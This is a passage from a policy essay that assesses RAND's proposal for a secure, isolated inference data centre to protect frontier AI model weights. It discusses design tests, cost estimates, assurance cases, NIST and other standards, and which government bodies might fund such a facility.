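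Nevo, who led the 2024 report, later made a similar distinction in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, writing that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. This does not contradict RAND's claim, because an SIDC gives up full use. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 does not contradict it either, because that target is for whole laboratories, including training.

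Choosing an easier problem can therefore explain most of the change in RAND's position. But the choice does not help with the AI chips, because inference runs on the same commercial accelerators as training. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL5 limits hardware suppliers to the organization itself or "an extremely reliable source," and an assessor would have to decide whether a commercial chipmaker qualifies. The benchmark also requires eight independent security layers. An SIDC's owner might struggle to identify eight, because many of the facility's protections depend on the same building and the same few people.

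The main parts of an SIDC have been used separately, with varying success:

| Part | Existing record | What the whole facility would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Data diodes | Long use between classified networks | No other path connects the realms |
| Formal proofs | The seL4 kernel and other small programs | The manufactured boundary devices match the proven designs |
| Shielded enclosures | Tests reaching 100 decibels | The shielding still works with the power and cooling that AI racks need |
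| Guarded rooms and two-person rules | Classified government sites | A very small staff can keep AI hardware running |
| AI accelerators | Commercial data centers | Nobody has altered the chips or their firmware |

Isolated inference also has a precedent. In 2024, Microsoft gave US intelligence agencies access to a version of GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection, and kept the model static so it would not learn from their questions. This supports RAND's view that some users will accept a fixed, isolated model. It provides little evidence about whether the rest of the design would stop a top-priority operation, because Microsoft's service, as far as is publicly known, was not built around formally verified one-way links.

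### What a prototype would have to show

RAND's summary does not list the tests a prototype should pass, but the weak points of the design suggest several.

Engineers would first have to show that the realms are as separate as they are in the drawings. Six realms have 30 possible one-way connections between them, and most should not exist. For each one that should not exist, someone has to check for cables, shared clocks, shared power equipment and management controllers.

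To test for theft, the owner could fill the weight storage with a terabyte of random numbers and give a test team complete control of the computation realm. Other members of the team would wait outside with receivers. Nobody can compress or guess random numbers, so any data the group outside recovers must have come out of the building. If the output gate is limited to 10 megabytes a day, the team should recover at most 300 megabytes through it in 30 days. If the team recovers more, either the gate is faulty or there is another way out. From level 4 upward, RAND's 2024 benchmark already calls for automated and manual attempts to steal the weights.

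A test for tampering is harder to design than one for theft, but probably more informative, because dividing the facility does less to prevent tampering. After the model is loaded, the team could change a few weights to alter its answers on a subject the trial questions do not cover, then see how long the operators take to notice. If they never notice, they cannot promise that the model is intact, even if the facility protects it well against theft.

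Repairs need a long trial. NIST says that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. If a site with 100,000 AI chips has one failure an hour, a facility with 72 chips would have one about every 58 days at the same rate, which a pair of technicians visiting weekly could handle. Unusual faults are a bigger concern because they tempt a technician to plug in a laptop. A prototype would have to run for a year or more to have many of them.

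Comer and Young concluded that designers can balance the conflicting demands of security and usability, and that considering users' needs had resolved some of their debates about security. Their slides include no results from a user trial. Even if nobody broke into a prototype, it would fail if analysts found it so slow that they pasted documents into a less secure system instead.

Nevo wants the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy to fund or build small pilot facilities that support inference but not the main stage of training. The pilots would test individual components, train staff and settle design problems before anyone built a full-scale site. Nevo would also use them for sensitive government work and, in an emergency, to house models found after training to need strong protection.

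These uses partly conflict. Test teams need to open cabinets, attach devices and install malicious code, and after that nobody should trust that equipment with an agency's secrets. The owner would need a second set of hardware or a thorough rebuild. The emergency shelter would help only if the developer could find and erase every other copy of the model.

Testing a facility with an open-weight model avoids exposing anything secret, but a November joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete with China's on price and performance. It also found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. This risk is tolerable in a pilot that tests diodes and shielding with made-up requests, but it makes a Chinese model a poor choice for a pilot that real analysts rely on.

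### Cost, size and time

RAND's summary gives no cost, size or schedule, but the figures in earlier sections allow a very rough estimate of what the AI hardware for a pilot would cost. The example model's terabyte of weights fits in the memory of one current rack of AI chips, which costs $4 million at MIRI's price of $32 million for eight. One rack can generate far more than the roughly 2 million tokens a day, or 23 a second on average, that the output gate releases. A second rack to check the answers would bring the total to $8 million.

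The custom devices, proofs, shielded rooms, guards and vetting could easily cost more than the racks. A pilot could plausibly cost tens of millions of dollars in total, though this is a guess. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to need tens of billions, but most of that difference comes from size and from training, so the larger figure is a poor guide to the price of a small SIDC.

The schedule depends heavily on the building. Nevo proposes a feasibility study that would include existing government and commercial sites suitable for conversion. Using a guarded government building would save time, but IAPS warns that adding security later is more complicated and expensive, and that some features must be built in from the start. Shielding around power cables and cooling pipes is probably one such feature. An owner could reasonably put the first prototype in an existing building, accept imperfect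 shielding, and use measurements from it to design a new building.

Waiting for AI chips with every security feature that Thiergart and colleagues want would delay the first facilities by years, so those facilities will have to use chips that lack some of the features.

### How an outsider could judge the result

An owner who has spent this much will want to declare success. A written assurance case gives an outside assessor a way to disagree. For each unacceptable loss, this written argument breaks down the claim that the facility prevents it into smaller claims, until each rests on evidence that somebody can check. Britain has required a similar document, called a safety case, for offshore oil installations since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

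For the earlier example model, one part of the argument might claim that an intruder who controls the computation realm would need more than five years to send out a usable copy of the weights. It would rest on these smaller claims:

- A usable copy takes up at least 20 gigabytes. The evidence is published research on compressing models.
- The output gate releases at most 10 megabytes a day. The evidence is a proof of the circuit's design and a laboratory examination of chips from the same batch.
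- The logging line carries at most 250,000 bytes a day. The evidence is of the same kind.
- No other cable leaves the computation realm. The evidence is an inspection.
- Radio waves, sound, water pipes and power cables carry a negligible amount. The evidence is a set of measurements at full load.

The two permitted routes add up to 10.25 megabytes a day, so stealing 20 gigabytes would take about 5.3 years and the main claim holds. If inspectors measured a possible leak of 1,280 bits per second through the power cables, that would add almost 14 megabytes a day and cut the time to 2.3 years. The claim would fail, even though the proof of the gate would still be correct. Without the leak, the claim would still fail if researchers learned to compress the model to half the size, because the time would drop to 2.7 years. The assessor therefore has to reopen the case whenever one of its assumptions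 changes, even if the facility stays the same.

An assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An SIDC's assessor should be free to reject the case and should ask what evidence would disprove each claim.

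Independent accreditation is hard to arrange. Under the SL5 Task Force's draft, a company's chief security officer or site security manager would decide whether its building passes. That is practical for a private lab with no government sponsor, but these employees might have to fail their own employer's most expensive project. An intelligence agency that accredited its own SIDC would have a similar conflict of interest. A different agency could do the inspection, but it would learn a good deal about the facility's weaknesses.

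Attack exercises would test the parts of the argument that inspectors got wrong. RAND's 2024 benchmark includes testing by an elite outside team from level 3 upward. The team would have substantial funding, access to the design and code, and a chance to act as insiders. Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to lead quarterly exercises against strategically important AI systems. These would use previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and stolen employee credentials, not all of which commercial testers can imitate.

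Even these exercises are small compared with the threat. A team of 30 working for three months puts in 7.5 person-years, while Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for three years, which is 3,000 person-years, or 400 times as much. If the smaller team's attack succeeds, that is strong evidence that the facility is unsafe, but if it fails, that is only weak evidence that the facility is safe. Proofs and measurements deserve more weight for the claims they cover, because they do not depend on how long someone spent attacking the facility.

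### Standards that cover part of the work

NIST's draft SP 800-239 says that AI data centers lack established security standards and best practices. It compares them with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidelines, and makes basic recommendations where the two differ. The comment period ran from July 27 to September 25.

An SIDC's assessor could use the draft as a list of threats to the computers, including altered firmware, weak management controllers and chips that miscalculate. The draft also mentions that high-security facilities can limit the rate of traffic in and out, a measure similar to the output gate. It recommends "verification-by-design," meaning tests and compliance checks from the earliest stages of development, which fits RAND's approach well.

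Other parts of NIST's draft suit an SIDC poorly. The draft recommends extensive logs of requests and answers and continuous real-time monitoring, both of which would need more outgoing data than an SIDC can safely allow. It leaves the building, its power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. NIST's standards also do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve, so an intelligence agency, the most likely customer for an SIDC, could ignore the final version.

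The Foundation for American Innovation's February gap analysis covers data centers that train frontier models for a single owner. It found that common standards rely on inspecting traffic entering and leaving the data center, but most traffic in a training cluster moves between AI chips, too fast for ordinary monitoring tools. The standards also include too little about checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, and rarely require enough protection against radio and other emissions.

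Some of these gaps nearly disappear in an SIDC. It has no training checkpoints, and its designers do not need to inspect the traffic between AI chips if they assume that an intruder controls the computation realm. The gaps involving firmware, emissions and the small number of chip suppliers remain. The foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where AI hardware needs different ones. The SL5 Task Force's draft follows a similar plan, so the quickest way to produce an SIDC standard may be to remove the parts of that draft about training and add requirements for one-way links and proofs.

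RAND does not appear to have published the level 3 standard that its researcher Jair Aguirre presented at NIST's workshop on July 22. Level 3 is too low to certify an SIDC, but the standard might help the owner by setting a minimum for the developer that supplies the weights. Two other talks at the workshop covered the SL5 Task Force's adaptation of ICD 705 for AI facilities and a framework for AI data center security from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Together these might eventually cover most of what an assessor needs, apart from the proofs.

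### Who could order one

A military or intelligence agency could probably order a pilot without a new law, since such agencies already buy classified computing. They could also cite the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, which has a section on building high-security data centers for military and intelligence use and calls for new technical standards for them. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes NIST's July draft as carrying out that call. But the draft is an analysis of the computing environment, still far from a standard that an agency could put in a contract.

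Private companies have less reason to pay. IAPS argues that they underinvest in security because some of the harm from a breach falls on the country and their competitors. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw for use in a future war, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind rivals that do not. The customer gets most of the benefit from an SIDC because it keeps the customer's questions secret, so it makes sense for the customer to pay.

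Nevo proposes that the government own the full-scale facilities and run them with private partners, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. This arrangement suits an SIDC because the government could supply the clearances, counterintelligence and attack teams that RAND expected SL5 to require. The White House would coordinate the agencies over two to three years, though Nevo thinks each step is worth taking even without a central plan.

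Other proposals would affect an SIDC only indirectly. *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes faster permits and help with financing for AI companies that make security commitments. It concerns clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about 25,000 times the power of a two-rack pilot, which would hardly need the help. In June, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposed making AI data centers an official critical infrastructure sector, with minimum federal standards for cyber and physical security. Those standards would apply to far more buildings than an SIDC program and would presumably be far less strict.

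Washington took more interest in late 2026, mostly in protecting the laboratories. On November 20, the House committee's joint report recommended sharing threat information and strengthening defenses as part of a response to Chinese AI models. On November 30, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government must treat the labs' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

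Four months after RAND published its proposal, no agency, AI company or legislature appears to have publicly responded. An intelligence agency that wanted an SIDC might well keep its plans secret, so the silence is weak evidence about government interest. But it does mean that no one has yet publicly tested RAND's claim, either by critiquing it in detail or by trying to build the facility.
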